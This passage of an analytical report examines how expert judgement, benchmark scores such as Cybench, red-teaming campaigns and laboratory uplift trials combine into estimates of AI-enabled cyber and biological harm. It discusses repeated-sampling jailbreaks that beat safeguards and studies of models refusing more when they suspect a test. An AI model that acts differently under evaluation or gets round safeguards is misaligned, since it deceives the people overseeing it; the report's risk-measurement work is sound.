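The confidence intervals show how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts, not how far the experts might be from the truth. Saeri and colleagues say that the figures summarise belief and are not calibrated frequencies, but this caution is easily dropped when the results are summarised. For example, a heading on the project's summary page, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, states that 18 of the 24 risks "carry ≥10% probability of catastrophic outcomes".

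These probabilities can't be added up either. If 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% (1 − 0.9¹⁸). Saeri and colleagues did not ask for that overall probability, and they warn that the outcomes are probably correlated. The categories also overlap, so a biological weapon made with AI help could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons.

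Average severity is a poor guide to expected harm because it treats the steps between levels as equal. Suppose one risk is certain to cause 1,000 deaths, which puts it at level 4. Another has an even chance of causing 50 deaths (level 3) or two million (level 5). Both average 4, but the second's expected death toll is about 1,000 times as high. With the experts' full distributions, a funder can at least look at the catastrophic end separately, which the 1-to-5 ratings in the survey by O'Brien and colleagues don't allow.

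Saeri and colleagues discuss several weaknesses of their study. The experts are specialists in AI risk with no record of accurate forecasting, and people who volunteer for such a study may be unusually worried. A loss of $50bn falls between the severe and catastrophic levels, because the organisers raised the financial threshold for catastrophe after a pilot. The ranking also depends on the question asked. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth of the 24 risks when all participants picked their three greatest concerns, but 20th on severity.

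The mitigation scenario seems at first to show where money would do the most good. The experts lowered their estimates for all 24 risks, though none fell below a 5% chance of catastrophe. Only five remained above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and concentration of power. The estimate for dangerous capabilities fell by about ten percentage points, one of the largest reductions.

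Saeri and colleagues give three possible reasons for such large falls. The experts may think these risks are easier to reduce, they may expect work already under way to succeed, or the estimates may have fallen further because they started higher. The study can't show which of these explains the falls. The description of mitigation was also deliberately brief, so one expert may have imagined strict licensing laws while another imagined better software filters.

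### Using the ratings to shorten a list

Nobody can build risk models for 105 research areas, so a funder has to start with a cruder method. The broad pattern in the survey by O'Brien and colleagues is more believable than any single rank. Evaluation and monitoring areas are concentrated near the top, and the mathematical theory of deep learning is near the bottom. Detecting hidden capabilities and improving evaluation methods also scored well, and each had 14 to 16 raters, so those results depend less on one or two people.

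The organisers could reasonably treat the top 15 or 20 areas as one group and examine them all. They should also look briefly at the 29 areas that O'Brien and colleagues dropped, because those areas have no score rather than a low one. They could ask a few specialists in each of these whether it belongs on the shortlist.

Ratings can also reveal subjects that the usual priorities miss. All the survey's areas on interactions between several AI agents scored in the top 30, yet neither the AI Security Institute nor Open Philanthropy put them on its list. Respondents suggested 16 areas that the organisers had not included. It is harder to conclude from ratings that an area lacks money. O'Brien and colleagues call dangerous-capability evaluations underfunded, but the ratings contain no figures for existing spending. Five of the 31 respondents who favoured such work wrote that a lack of funding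 for top talent was the main obstacle.

### What the ratings leave out

The funder still has to choose between a year of cyber red-teaming, a biology uplift study and a set of deception tests. The Delphi study can't separate these options because one of its categories combines cyberattacks with biological weapons, and another, for dangerous capabilities, includes cyberattacks, weapons development and deception. Saeri and colleagues used broad categories to keep the questionnaire manageable, which was sensible for their purpose, but a funder pays for a particular test of a particular model.

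The cost of individual tests is also missing. O'Brien and colleagues asked what $10m would achieve in an area, so a $200,000 set of biology questions and a $5m laboratory trial would both receive the 20.22 for CBRN evaluations. Saeri and colleagues did not ask about cost at all, and they say their ranking reflects perceived danger, not a comparison of costs and benefits.

A high rating also doesn't mean that a test will reveal anything new. Suppose everyone expects the next model to score above 95% on an existing cyber benchmark. Experts could rate cyber evaluations as important and tractable and still learn almost nothing from running that benchmark. Open Philanthropy's requirement that benchmarks be difficult guards against this, but neither study included a question about it.

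Finally, the ratings do not show whether a test can measure a risk or whether anyone would act on the result. Some risks in the Delphi study depend mainly on things that no test of a model measures. The experts gave environmental harm a 12% chance of catastrophe even with mitigation, but a funder worried about that should pay for data on electricity and water use rather than red-teaming. Where tests can measure a risk, Leicht complained, companies often published worrying results and released the model unchanged. If that happens, a highly rated test may not reduce harm.

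Organisers could collect some of the missing information by asking about named tests instead of subjects. For each shortlisted test, they could state the price and ask experts what result they expect, how much a surprising result would change their estimate of harm, and what the developer or regulator would then do differently. For five tests, this would add perhaps half an hour per expert. The answers would also quickly show whether any plausible result from a popular test would change anyone's mind.

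## How do experts turn a test result into a probability of harm?

Suppose a laboratory's new model solves 22 of the 40 puzzles in Cybench. No formula converts that score into a number of successful cyberattacks. Researchers at SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, have tried asking experts to estimate the conversion instead. They pick one puzzle and ask them how likely an attack is to succeed if that puzzle is the hardest one the attackers' AI model can solve. They then repeat the question with harder puzzles.

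### The Cybench pilot

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes the first trial of this method. In the scenario, a crime group sends targeted phishing emails to a large American company, gets into its systems and installs malware. The group then moves through the network to steal data or money, or to demand a ransom. The experts estimated only the probability that the group would succeed at one step, creating and deploying the malware. They had to assume that the phishing had worked and that the group could get round the AI model's safeguards.

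Professional forecasters in another study had put this chance at 25% without AI, and the experts started from that figure. They then considered five tasks from Cybench, which records how long the fastest human team took to solve each task, a rough measure of difficulty. The experts worked in two discussion groups, and the last two columns give each group's average final answer.

| Task | Fastest human team | What the solver must do | Group A | Group B |
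|---|---|---|---|---|
| It Has Begun | 7 minutes | Find hidden text in a malicious script | 28% | 27% |
| Network Tools | 42 minutes | Exploit a memory error in a network program | 42% | 28% |
| Unbreakable | 123 minutes | Get past a filter on Python commands | 39% | 30% |
| Just Another Pickle Jail | 244 minutes | Escape from a restricted Python environment | 58% | 33% |
| Frog WAF | 330 minutes | Get past a web firewall and run commands on the server | 72% | 38% |

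The online workshop lasted two hours. Of the 20 people invited, 11 accepted, but two could not attend and two left after an hour. Seven answered every question, but the organisers excluded two of them for misunderstanding the questions. That left five complete sets of answers, three from Group A and two from Group B. For each task, the experts had seven and a half minutes to read the material and make an estimate, five minutes to discuss it and two and a half minutes to revise it.

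The best AI models of the time could reliably solve most tasks that had taken the fastest team up to about half an hour. Murray and colleagues report that such models would raise the crime group's chance of success from 25% to between 30% and 35%. A model that could solve the whole benchmark would raise it to between 40% and 65%.

None of the five experts gave a final answer between 40% and 65% for the hardest task. Two said 70%, one said 75%, and the other two said 38%. The published range describes uncertainty about the average, but a reader could easily mistake it for the range of the experts' answers.

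Group A argued that many crime groups have limited technical skills, so a model that solves hard problems would help them a great deal. It also thought the harder tasks came close to real malware work. Group B argued that each puzzle is an isolated problem, while real malware development is messy and involves many connected ones. It also argued that few people know how to use an AI model effectively for such work.

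The two groups therefore disagreed mainly about what the test shows. If Group B is right, another 40 puzzles of the same kind would hardly change anyone's estimate of real attacks. Murray and colleagues conclude that building more puzzles won't help, and recommend uplift studies, tests whose weaknesses differ, and research into why experts disagree. This is probably the pilot's most useful result for a funder, and it doesn't depend on the percentages being right.

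Discussion may have created some of the split. On the easiest task, one member of Group B began at 75% and dropped to 30% after hearing the others. On the fourth task, a member of Group A moved from 40% to 55%, towards colleagues who were at 55% and 60%. Another member of Group B wrote that the discussion changed which feature of the task to focus on. So the five answers may contain little more than two independent opinions. But the groups already differed on the second task, after a single five-minute discussion. Group A's first answers ranged from 35% to 55% and Group B's from 25% to 30%.

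With so few people, how their answers are pooled matters a lot. The five answers for the hardest task have a mean of 58% and a median of 70%. If Group B had included a third member who also said 38%, the mean would have fallen to 55% and the median to 54%.

The pilot also had some common drafting problems. Experts asked what defences the company had, how long the criminals had and whether the model could solve the task every time or just once. Some felt pushed to raise their estimate with each task because the tasks came in order of difficulty. The order was also questionable, since one expert thought the third task was more tedious than clever and rated a model that could solve it as less useful to criminals than one that could solve only the second.

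The figures also leave out safeguards. Suppose half of crime groups can get round a model's safeguards, and their chance of success is 58% while the rest stay at 25%. The average chance is then 0.5 × 58% + 0.5 × 25% ≈ 42%. A laboratory that took 58% as the average chance of success with its own model would ignore any protection its safeguards provide.

### Rising scores

Cybench scores have risen quickly. According to Murray and colleagues, GPT-4o solved 12.5% of the tasks in May 2024. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3-mini, both from early 2025, solved about 20%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% or 60% later that year (their study gives both figures).

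Developers have released stronger models since then. The experts' estimates for a model that solves the whole benchmark were hypothetical in March 2025, but they probably describe today's systems better than the estimates for models of that time do. With scores this close to the maximum, an organiser starting now should look for a harder test before recruiting anyone.

### From one step to yearly damage

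In December 2025 SaferAI published a method for modelling a whole attack, along with nine cyber risk models built with it. Murray and colleagues first estimate each factor in a scenario without AI, then ask experts how it changes as AI solves harder tasks in a relevant benchmark. The calculation for each scenario is

expected yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

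Modest changes in the factors can together produce a large change in the expected loss. In this invented example, no factor rises by more than half, but the expected loss rises from $10m to $27m.

| | Without AI | With AI | Increase | Share of the total increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 50 | 60 | × 1.2 | 18% |
| Attempts per attacker each year | 4 | 5 | × 1.25 | 22% |
| Chance of success | 10% | 15% | × 1.5 | 41% |
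| Damage per success | $0.5m | $0.6m | × 1.2 | 18% |
| Expected yearly loss | $10m | $27m | × 2.7 | |

The last column uses the rule from Murray and colleagues' cyber study. Because the factors multiply, each factor's share is the logarithm of its increase divided by the logarithm of the total increase. For the chance of success, that is ln 1.5/ln 2.7 = 41%. A funder could use these shares to decide which part of an attack to examine more closely, although a large share doesn't mean that the underlying estimate is uncertain.

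An attack's chance of success depends on a chain of steps. Murray and colleagues take the steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue that sorts attackers' actions into 14 tactics, such as getting into a network or moving through it. They include a tactic only if failing at it would ruin the attack. If an attacker needs every step, they multiply the steps' probabilities. If there are two ways to complete a step, with chances of 30% and 20%, an attacker who can try both independently completes it 44% of the time. That falls to at most 30%, the chance for the better way, if trying one rules out the other.

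Estimates for the scenario without AI come from crime statistics, case studies and security companies' reports, and a specialist reviews each set. Murray and colleagues tested one reviewer by changing three of his 12 probabilities and the reasons given for them, and he objected to all three. This is encouraging, but it shows only that one person can spot deliberately altered figures.

The question about AI is also clearer than in the pilot. "The hardest task the model can solve" now means that the model succeeds more than nine times in ten on that task and on easier ones, and usually fails on harder ones. Experts also have weeks instead of 15 minutes per task, but the workload is heavy. The model of ransomware attacks on small firms has ten factors and five levels of AI ability, so each expert faces up to 50 of IDEA's four-part questions. Murray and colleagues approached 43 specialists, and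 nine agreed to take part. To limit the number of questions, they left out steps that already succeed at least 85% of the time without AI, since even a perfect AI model could raise the success rate of such a step by less than a fifth.

Another method uses costs. Murray and colleagues describe work by Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who drew on more than 12,000 real incidents in which attackers tried to use AI. The DeepMind team looks for bottlenecks, steps that take at least 10% of an attack's resources, and measures how much AI cuts the cost of each. Suppose an attack costs $10,000, including $4,000 for one bottleneck. If AI halves the cost of the bottleneck, the attack costs $8,000, and the same budget pays for 25% more attacks. Costs may be easier to observe than chances of success, but analysts have to convert time, skill and money into one unit and estimate how many attackers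 will take advantage of the saving.

### Carrying uncertainty through the calculation

Because experts give ranges rather than single numbers, the analysts combine their estimates using Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation with randomly drawn inputs. In each run, they draw every factor from the same expert's curves and multiply the values to get a yearly loss. If 900 of 10,000 results are above $1bn, the analysts can report a 9% chance that the expected yearly loss exceeds $1bn.

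The result is an expected loss, but summaries can easily drop the word "expected". Suppose everyone knows that an attack has a 1% chance of happening each year and would cost $1bn. The expected loss is $10m in every run of the simulation, so the output shows no uncertainty, even though actual losses would be zero in 99 years out of 100 and $1bn in the other. The simulation covers only uncertainty about the factors and leaves out chance variation from year to year. An insurer or government that wants to know how bad next year could be needs a second layer of simulation, which Murray and colleagues mention as a possible extension.

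A few high results can dominate the average. For ransomware attacks on small firms, the human experts' average loss was higher than the middle half of the simulated results. The same would happen if 80% of results were $10m and 20% were $500m, because the average would be $108m. In that case, a test that could rule out the $500m results would be worth far more than one that refined the $10m figure.

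### Steps that succeed or fail together

Suppose an attack needs three steps and each has a 50% chance of success. If the steps are independent, the whole attack succeeds 0.5³ = 12.5% of the time. If they always succeed or fail together, it succeeds 50% of the time, so analysts who wrongly assumed independence would underestimate the chance of success by a factor of four.

Real attacks fall somewhere in between, because a skilled group is likely to do well at every step and an unskilled one badly. Say half the groups have a 90% chance at each step and half have a 10% chance. The average chance at each step is still 50%, but the average chance of completing all three is (0.9³ + 0.1³)/2 = 36.5%.

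Murray and colleagues address this by asking for the chance of each step given that the previous one succeeded. A group that has completed one step is probably skilled, so an expert who applies the condition will give a higher number for the next. In the example, the correct answers are 50%, 82% and 89%, which multiply to 36.5%. An expert who forgets the condition and says 50% each time repeats the independence error, and nobody will notice from the answers alone. Organisers could check for this by asking each expert directly for the chance of completing the whole attack.

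Tying several steps to the same benchmark score also accounts for some of the correlation between them, since a better AI model helps with every step. It doesn't account for correlation caused by the attackers' own skill or the company's weak defences. Analysts could add those to the risk model as common causes, but experts would then have to estimate every step for each level of skill or defence.

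Wrongly assuming that steps are independent can make an attack look too unlikely and AI look too helpful. Suppose AI raises the chance of success at each of the attack's three steps from 50% to 60%. If the steps are independent, the attack's chance of success rises from 12.5% to 21.6%, an uplift ratio of 1.73. If they succeed or fail together, it rises from 50% to 60%, a ratio of 1.2. Reports that give uplift only as a ratio may therefore be misleading.

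### What the nine cyber models found

The nine scenarios range from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Murray and colleagues compare three levels of AI: none, the best available in late 2025, and a model that solves every task in Cybench and in BountyBench, a set of 40 real software vulnerabilities. Because the human panel covered only the ransomware attacks on small firms, the results for all nine scenarios come from language models playing the part of experts.

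Expected losses were higher with late-2025 AI than without it in seven of the nine scenarios, and higher still with a model that solves both benchmarks. Expected losses from amateur phishing rose most with late-2025 AI. AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones. None of the four factors drove the increase in every scenario, and the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor. Murray and colleagues also compared attacks on small and large organisations to see whether AI would let criminals move to bigger targets. They found no clear evidence of this for ransomware and mixed evidence for attacks on infrastructure.

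The count of seven out of nine is weak evidence that AI increases cybercrime in general, because the researchers included only scenarios in which they expected AI to help noticeably. The two decreases, in state espionage and in ransomware attacks on large firms, are also doubtful. They arose partly because the simulated experts thought current AI would hinder skilled attackers. But the simulated experts also gave narrower ranges than the original estimates, which can lower the mean even when the most likely value rises. For example, an estimate without AI that has a minimum of 1, a most likely value of 2 and a maximum of 15 has a mean of 4 under the PERT formula. If the corresponding values with AI are 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5, the most likely value rises by 25% but the mean falls to 2.5.

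Murray and colleagues present their study as a demonstration and advise against using its exact figures for decisions. The pattern of disagreement may be more informative. In the ransomware scenario, the human experts' estimates varied much more for quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage, than for the probabilities of steps, partly because a probability can't exceed 100%. A benchmark measures what a model can do, and gives little direct information about how many people will turn to crime or how much a victim will pay. If most of the uncertainty is about those quantities, a funder might learn more from better crime data than from another test of the model.

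Another gap is that none of the more than 20 cyber benchmarks Murray and colleagues looked at met their criteria for social engineering, the tricks attackers use to persuade people to hand over passwords or money. They used the two technical benchmarks for those steps too. Yet the largest increase at the late-2025 level was for phishing, and the simulated experts attributed this to AI's ability to write personalised emails and gather information about victims. That estimate depends little on how many security puzzles a model can solve. A test of AI-assisted phishing would measure the relevant skill much more directly.

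### One broad question or many narrow ones?

An organiser could skip the chain of steps, describe the new AI model in detail and ask experts how much damage it will cause in a year. Murray and colleagues prefer narrower questions, which are easier to think about and whose answers show which steps matter. But they acknowledge that someone who estimates a broad outcome can draw on everything they know about it, including methods of attack that the analysts never listed. Experts who answer narrow questions may also picture different methods, so that their combined answers don't describe any attack that could really happen.

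Critics of narrow questions object, more basically, that experts who agree about every step but disagree about the total damage must disagree about something the questions left out. Multiplying the agreed estimates hides that disagreement inside a model the organisers chose. In cybercrime, the missing part could easily matter most. More people attack when an attack becomes profitable, companies spend more on defence when they lose money, governments may step in, and defenders can use AI to find and repair their own weaknesses.

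How attackers and companies respond to AI could have a large effect on losses. Suppose there are 200 attacks a year, each success costs $1m, and AI raises the success rate from 10% to 30%. A model that holds everything else fixed predicts that annual losses will rise from $20m to $60m. If the number of attacks also doubles because they are more profitable, losses reach $120m. If companies instead strengthen their defences and the success rate falls back to 12%, losses are only $24m. Experts' answers to questions about individual steps would not show which outcome to expect.

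Defenders of narrow questions reply that experts who disagree about a total may have different scenarios in mind, and that a broad question gives no way to tell. Narrow questions let the organisers settle the scenario first and then find out what disagreement remains. A few studies also suggest that breaking a question into parts gives better estimates, but they date from the 1980s and 1990s and did not deal with AI. Nobody seems to have compared the two approaches on AI risk.

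The critics have a good case when the goal is an accurate total. Ranking tests also requires estimates for the individual steps, because a test usually provides evidence about one or two of them, and an estimate of total damage doesn't show what that evidence would change. Asking experts for both the steps and the total takes little extra effort. If an expert's steps imply $20m of damage but she directly estimates $200m, the organisers should ask why the figures differ. She may have made a mistake with the steps or know about something missing from the model.

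### Broad questions about worms and epidemics

*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a study by Halstead and Righetti (2025), used the broad approach. A worm is a malicious program that spreads between computers by itself. The researchers asked experts to estimate the damage from worms in 2026, with and without a certain AI capability being widely available. The median estimate of the chance that at least one worm attack would cause $10bn or more in damage was roughly three times as high with the capability as without it. The median estimate of total expected damage was two to five times as high, reaching tens of billions of dollars a year.

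The study concludes that AI companies have a reason, at least on first inspection, to test for the capability. That seems fair despite the small sample, because a test for damage on that scale would be worth considering unless it were very expensive or uninformative. But the experts disagreed about which safeguards and release policies would best reduce the risk, so a laboratory could detect the capability and still not know what to do about it.

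A broad question can also start from the result of an uplift study. Murray and colleagues describe work by Righetti that supposes AI raises the share of science and engineering undergraduates able to make a virus as complex as influenza by ten percentage points. The work estimates how much this would increase the probability of a lone terrorist starting an epidemic. Experts have to infer less from such a result than from a quiz score, because an uplift study measures what people can do with the model's help. They must still judge how many people with this ability would want to cause an epidemic.

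The Forecasting Research Institute asked specialists similar conditional questions in 2025. The specialists estimated the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people, and then the chance if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. The median estimate reportedly rose from 0.3% to 1.5%. Over ten years, the chance of at least one such epidemic would be 3% at the lower rate and 14% at the higher rate.

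The typical specialist reportedly expected AI to reach that level only after 2030, but testing suggested that a model had already done so in 2025. If it had, the specialists' answers imply a current risk of 1.5% a year. The answer to a conditional question can remain useful even when people badly misjudge how soon the condition will be met. But a specialist who learns that AI passed the test five years early could reasonably conclude either that AI may be more dangerous than she thought or that the test may be easier to pass without the skills needed in a real laboratory. A funder should therefore ask the specialists again before relying on the 1.5%.

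## How are expert estimates combined with test results and incident data?

An expert's estimate can go out of date as soon as someone runs a new test or reports a new attack. The standard way to revise it is Bayesian updating. Analysts start with the expert's probability distribution, called the prior. They multiply the probability of each possible value by how probable the new evidence would be if that value were true, then rescale the results so they sum to one. The result is the posterior distribution.

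### Updating an expert's estimate

Suppose a laboratory wants to know how often its model's safeguards fail when someone asks for help with a cyberattack. An expert's view fits a Beta(1, 19) distribution, with a mean of 1/(1 + 19) = 5%. Red-teamers then make 100 independent attempts to get past the safeguards, and the safeguards hold every time.

With a Beta prior, the analysts only have to add. The number of failures goes on the first parameter and the number of times the safeguards held goes on the second:

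- Prior: Beta(1, 19), mean 5%
- Evidence: 0 failures in 100 trials
- Posterior: Beta(1, 119), mean 1/120 = 0.8%

Before the test, the expert thought there was a 5% chance that the failure rate was above 14.6%, and afterwards she thought there was the same chance that it was above 2.5%.

The two parameters of a Beta prior add up to its effective sample size, the number of trials the expert's opinion counts as. Beta(1, 19) counts as 20 trials, so 100 real trials get five times the weight. A colleague whose view fits Beta(10, 190) also expects a 5% failure rate, but her opinion counts as 200 trials, so 100 real trials without a failure lower her mean only to 10/300 = 3.3%.

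If an expert is overconfident, her prior carries the weight of too many trials, so new evidence changes it too little. The analysts can check this by telling her how many test results her answers are equivalent to, for example 200. If that sounds absurd to her, she should widen her range.

### How much should each test count?

The calculation above treats the red-teamers' attempts as a random sample of real attacks, which they are not. If the panel judges that each attempt provides only a fifth as much evidence as a real attack, the analysts add 20 successes instead of 100. The posterior becomes Beta(1, 39), with a mean of 2.5%, three times the estimate without the discount.

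The panel should decide how much to discount trials that find no failure before the test is run, and members with a stake in the outcome should not take part in that decision. Anyone who sets the discount after seeing the results can choose one that gives the estimate they want. A laboratory that wants to release its model will be tempted to apply no discount, and a firm hoping for another red-teaming contract will be tempted to apply a large one.

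The organisers can ask the experts what failure rate they would expect after 100 clean trials, instead of asking them to name a fraction. If the expert who started with Beta(1, 19) answers 2.5%, then 1/(20 + 100d) = 0.025, so her discount d is 0.2.

A fixed discount works badly if the test might be unable to detect failures at all. If each clean trial counts as a fifth of a trial, 10,000 of them would lower the mean to 0.05%. But if the red-teamers lack the skill to get past any safeguards, clean trials are no evidence that the safeguards work, no matter how many there are.

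Suppose instead that the experts think there is a 20% chance that the test is useless in this way, and would otherwise count each trial in full. After 100 clean trials, the probability that the test is useless rises to 61%, and the expected failure rate falls only to 3.4%. After 10,000 clean trials, that probability is above 99% and the expected failure rate is back to almost 5%, because a working test would be very unlikely to find no failures in that many trials, and the most likely explanation is that the test is useless.

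### Why a clean result can mean little

The likelihood ratio measures the strength of a piece of evidence. It is the probability of the evidence if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if a rival hypothesis is true. Multiplying the prior odds by the likelihood ratio gives the posterior odds, so a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a paper from July, applies this to tests that find no harm. In the main example, a model produces harmful output either at a rate p or at half that rate. If it gives no harmful output in n independent prompts, the likelihood ratio is

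[(1 − p)/(1 − p/2)]ⁿ

AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. Suppose someone thinks a model's harm rate is equally likely to be 1% or 0.5%. If the model passes all 520 prompts, the likelihood ratio of the higher rate to the lower is 0.07, and the probability of the higher rate falls from 50% to 7%. If the two rates are instead 0.1% and 0.05%, the ratio is 0.77 and the probability falls only to 44%. A model with a harm rate of 0.1% would still pass all 520 prompts 59% of the time.

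The number of prompts required grows in inverse proportion to the harm rate:

| Higher harm rate (p) | Clean prompts to halve the odds | To cut them tenfold | To cut them a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 0.001% | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

If no one can run more than 100,000 prompts, a clean result can't halve the odds for harms rarer than about 1 in 72,000. Kaur concludes that laboratories should stop asking for bigger benchmarks for such harms and rely on other kinds of evidence. No one knows which harms are that rare, and Kaur doesn't claim that any particular type of weapons assistance is among them.

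Expert opinion affects how much testing a laboratory needs to do. Suppose a regulator considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. If it starts out thinking that harm rates of 1% and 0.5% are equally likely, it needs to see 915 test prompts without a harmful response before approving a release. If an expert panel instead puts the probability of the higher rate at 10%, the requirement falls to 478. A panel that underestimates this probability would therefore lead the laboratory to test too little.

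Kaur also audited eight published test suites, the largest of which has 2,100 prompts. A model with a 1% harm rate has less than a 5% chance of completing 299 prompts without a harmful response, and seven of the eight suites are at least that long. For a harm rate of 0.1%, the same standard requires 2,995 prompts, more than any of the suites has. Detecting a difference between two models is harder. If their harm rates are 1% and 0.5%, the suites have only a 15% to 59% chance of detecting it.

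The audit is less informative about the individual suites than it might seem. Kaur assumed the harm rates, so only length varies between suites in the audit. One suite tests whether models refuse harmless requests and another is a multiple-choice quiz, so neither measures harmful help.

The paper's abstract also claims that, above a certain harm rate, a clean result is stronger evidence than a single reproduced failure. The calculation supports this, but the claim is easy to misread. When 520 prompts are used to decide between a harm rate of 1% and one of 0.5%, a single failure is also reassuring, because a model with the higher rate would be expected to fail about five times.

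The results depend on the prompts being independent, but benchmark prompts are often variations on a few templates. If 520 prompts come in families of ten, with a correlation of 0.1 within each family, they provide about as much information as 274 independent prompts. The 100 attempts in the earlier example might count for less for the same reason, even before any discount for realism.

Kaur works at APIsec Research Labs, part of a security-testing company, and so has a commercial interest in how laboratories test their models. But readers can check the arithmetic, and its core dates from 1983.

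Skilled red-teaming can provide much stronger evidence than a fixed list of prompts. Suppose a team breaks through 90% of the time when a model is unsafe and 10% of the time when it is acceptable. One unsuccessful campaign has a likelihood ratio of 0.1/0.9 = 0.11, about as strong as 4,400 clean prompts when p is 0.1%. If the team instead breaks through acceptable models 85% of the time, the ratio is 0.67, which is much weaker evidence. Interpreting an unsuccessful campaign therefore requires the team's success rate against acceptable models as well as unsafe ones.

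The whole campaign counts as one trial, even if it includes hundreds of prompts, because each prompt depends on the answers to earlier ones. To find out whether the team really succeeds 90% of the time, a laboratory has to have the team attack a model already known to be unsafe, called a positive control. Kaur says laboratories routinely build such models but almost never publish the success rate against them.

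### Why success rates often can't be compared

Red-teamers often report an attack success rate, the share of their goals for which an attack worked. A funder might want to combine rates from several exercises or use them to rank models. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), a paper mainly by Microsoft researchers, shows why this often fails.

In one published comparison, a new attack succeeded 89% of the time and an older one 31% of the time against the same model. The new attack had 392 tries at each request and submitted the most promising response, while the older attack had only one try. A request with a 1% chance of working on each try has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries.

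Chouldechova and colleagues sent plain harmful requests to an older Llama model up to 50 times each, at a raised randomness setting, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. In another study, the best of 17 attack techniques had scored 88% on the same model. The two studies judged success differently, so the figures aren't exactly comparable, but much of the techniques' apparent effectiveness may have come from repetition.

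Exercises also differ in what they count as harmful. One set of requests labelled forbidden included a question about how to use adult dating apps successfully. The software that judges the answers also makes mistakes, which may differ between models. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models each produce harmful output half the time and the judge correctly classifies 80% of each model's answers. For one model, the judge mostly errs by labelling harmless answers harmful, and for the other, by missing harmful ones, so the measured rates of harmful output are 60% and 46%.

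For rare harms, false alarms can outnumber the real cases. If a model gives harmful help in 0.1% of its answers, and the judge catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, the measured rate is about 1.1%, and more than 90% of the flagged answers are harmless. People need to check the flagged answers before the analysts enter them as failures in a Beta calculation.

The right measure also depends on the attacker in the risk model. Analysts should use the success rate over many attempts for a criminal who can keep trying without penalty, but the rate for a single attempt for one whose account is closed after one suspicious request. They can calculate both if red-teamers publish the result of every attempt.

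### Tests that understate the danger

Red-teamers may find nothing because they didn't try hard enough. If a team has a 3% chance of finding a serious weakness on each day of work, a two-day exercise will miss it 94% of the time, while a 40-day exercise will miss it 30% of the time. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) warn in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* that tests often underestimate what determined attackers can do when they combine a model with other tools. Red-teamers who find nothing should report how long they spent, what skills they had and which tools they used.

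A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) found that models refused more often when their written reasoning mentioned the possibility of a test, so safety tests could overstate how safely models behave in real use. This association doesn't show that noticing the test caused the refusals.

The evidence on the size of the problem is mixed. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites one study in which only five of 25 models showed a compliance gap of more than 1%, and another in which models' stated suspicion of a test had little effect on their behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, argues that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which aspect of awareness was measured.

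Analysts can include the chance of test awareness in the probability that the test is uninformative, as in the example with 10,000 trials, because no standard correction would suit every model. Running more prompts won't help if the model has recognised the test and behaves cautiously throughout.

### What a laboratory trial adds to expert opinion

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether AI helps novices with laboratory work relevant to making a virus. The trial randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use the internet alone or the internet plus AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The developers' safety classifiers were switched off. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks and received no technical instruction.

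The main outcome was success at all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus used in gene therapy. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have done anything from cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to multiplying it by 2.6. Hong and colleagues had designed the trial to detect a rise from 18.8% to 40.4%, a ratio of about 2.1, which falls within that interval. The estimate is imprecise because far fewer people succeeded than they had expected.

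The rest of the results suggest a modest benefit. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks. For growing cells, 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without it. Hong and colleagues also pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.4 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). But they chose that analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison.

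Even 1.4 is far below the 4.16-fold gain in accuracy (confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87) that *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* reported for novices working on screen. The two studies set different tasks, but the gap is a good reason to discount on-screen results heavily when estimating success in a real laboratory.

Experts forecast the laboratory trial's results before they came out. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, written for the Forecasting Research Institute, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people, including 30 superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions.

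| | Success without AI | Success with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, everyone | 12% | 27% |
| Median forecast, superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast, 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The trial clearly refuted the forecast of a 27% success rate with AI. If that forecast had been right, the chance of four or fewer successes among 77 people would have been about one in a million. But the result was consistent with the forecast that AI would roughly double the success rate, since the ratio of the two median forecasts, 2.25, lies within the trial's confidence interval.

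A Bayesian calculation shows how much the trial should change that forecast. Suppose an expert's median estimate of the ratio was 2.25, with a 95% range of 0.75 to 6.75. Analysts can average her estimate with the trial's on a logarithmic scale, giving more weight to the more precise one. Her new median is 1.4, with a range of 0.6 to 3.1. She should now expect much less help from AI, but she still can't rule out a ratio of 3.

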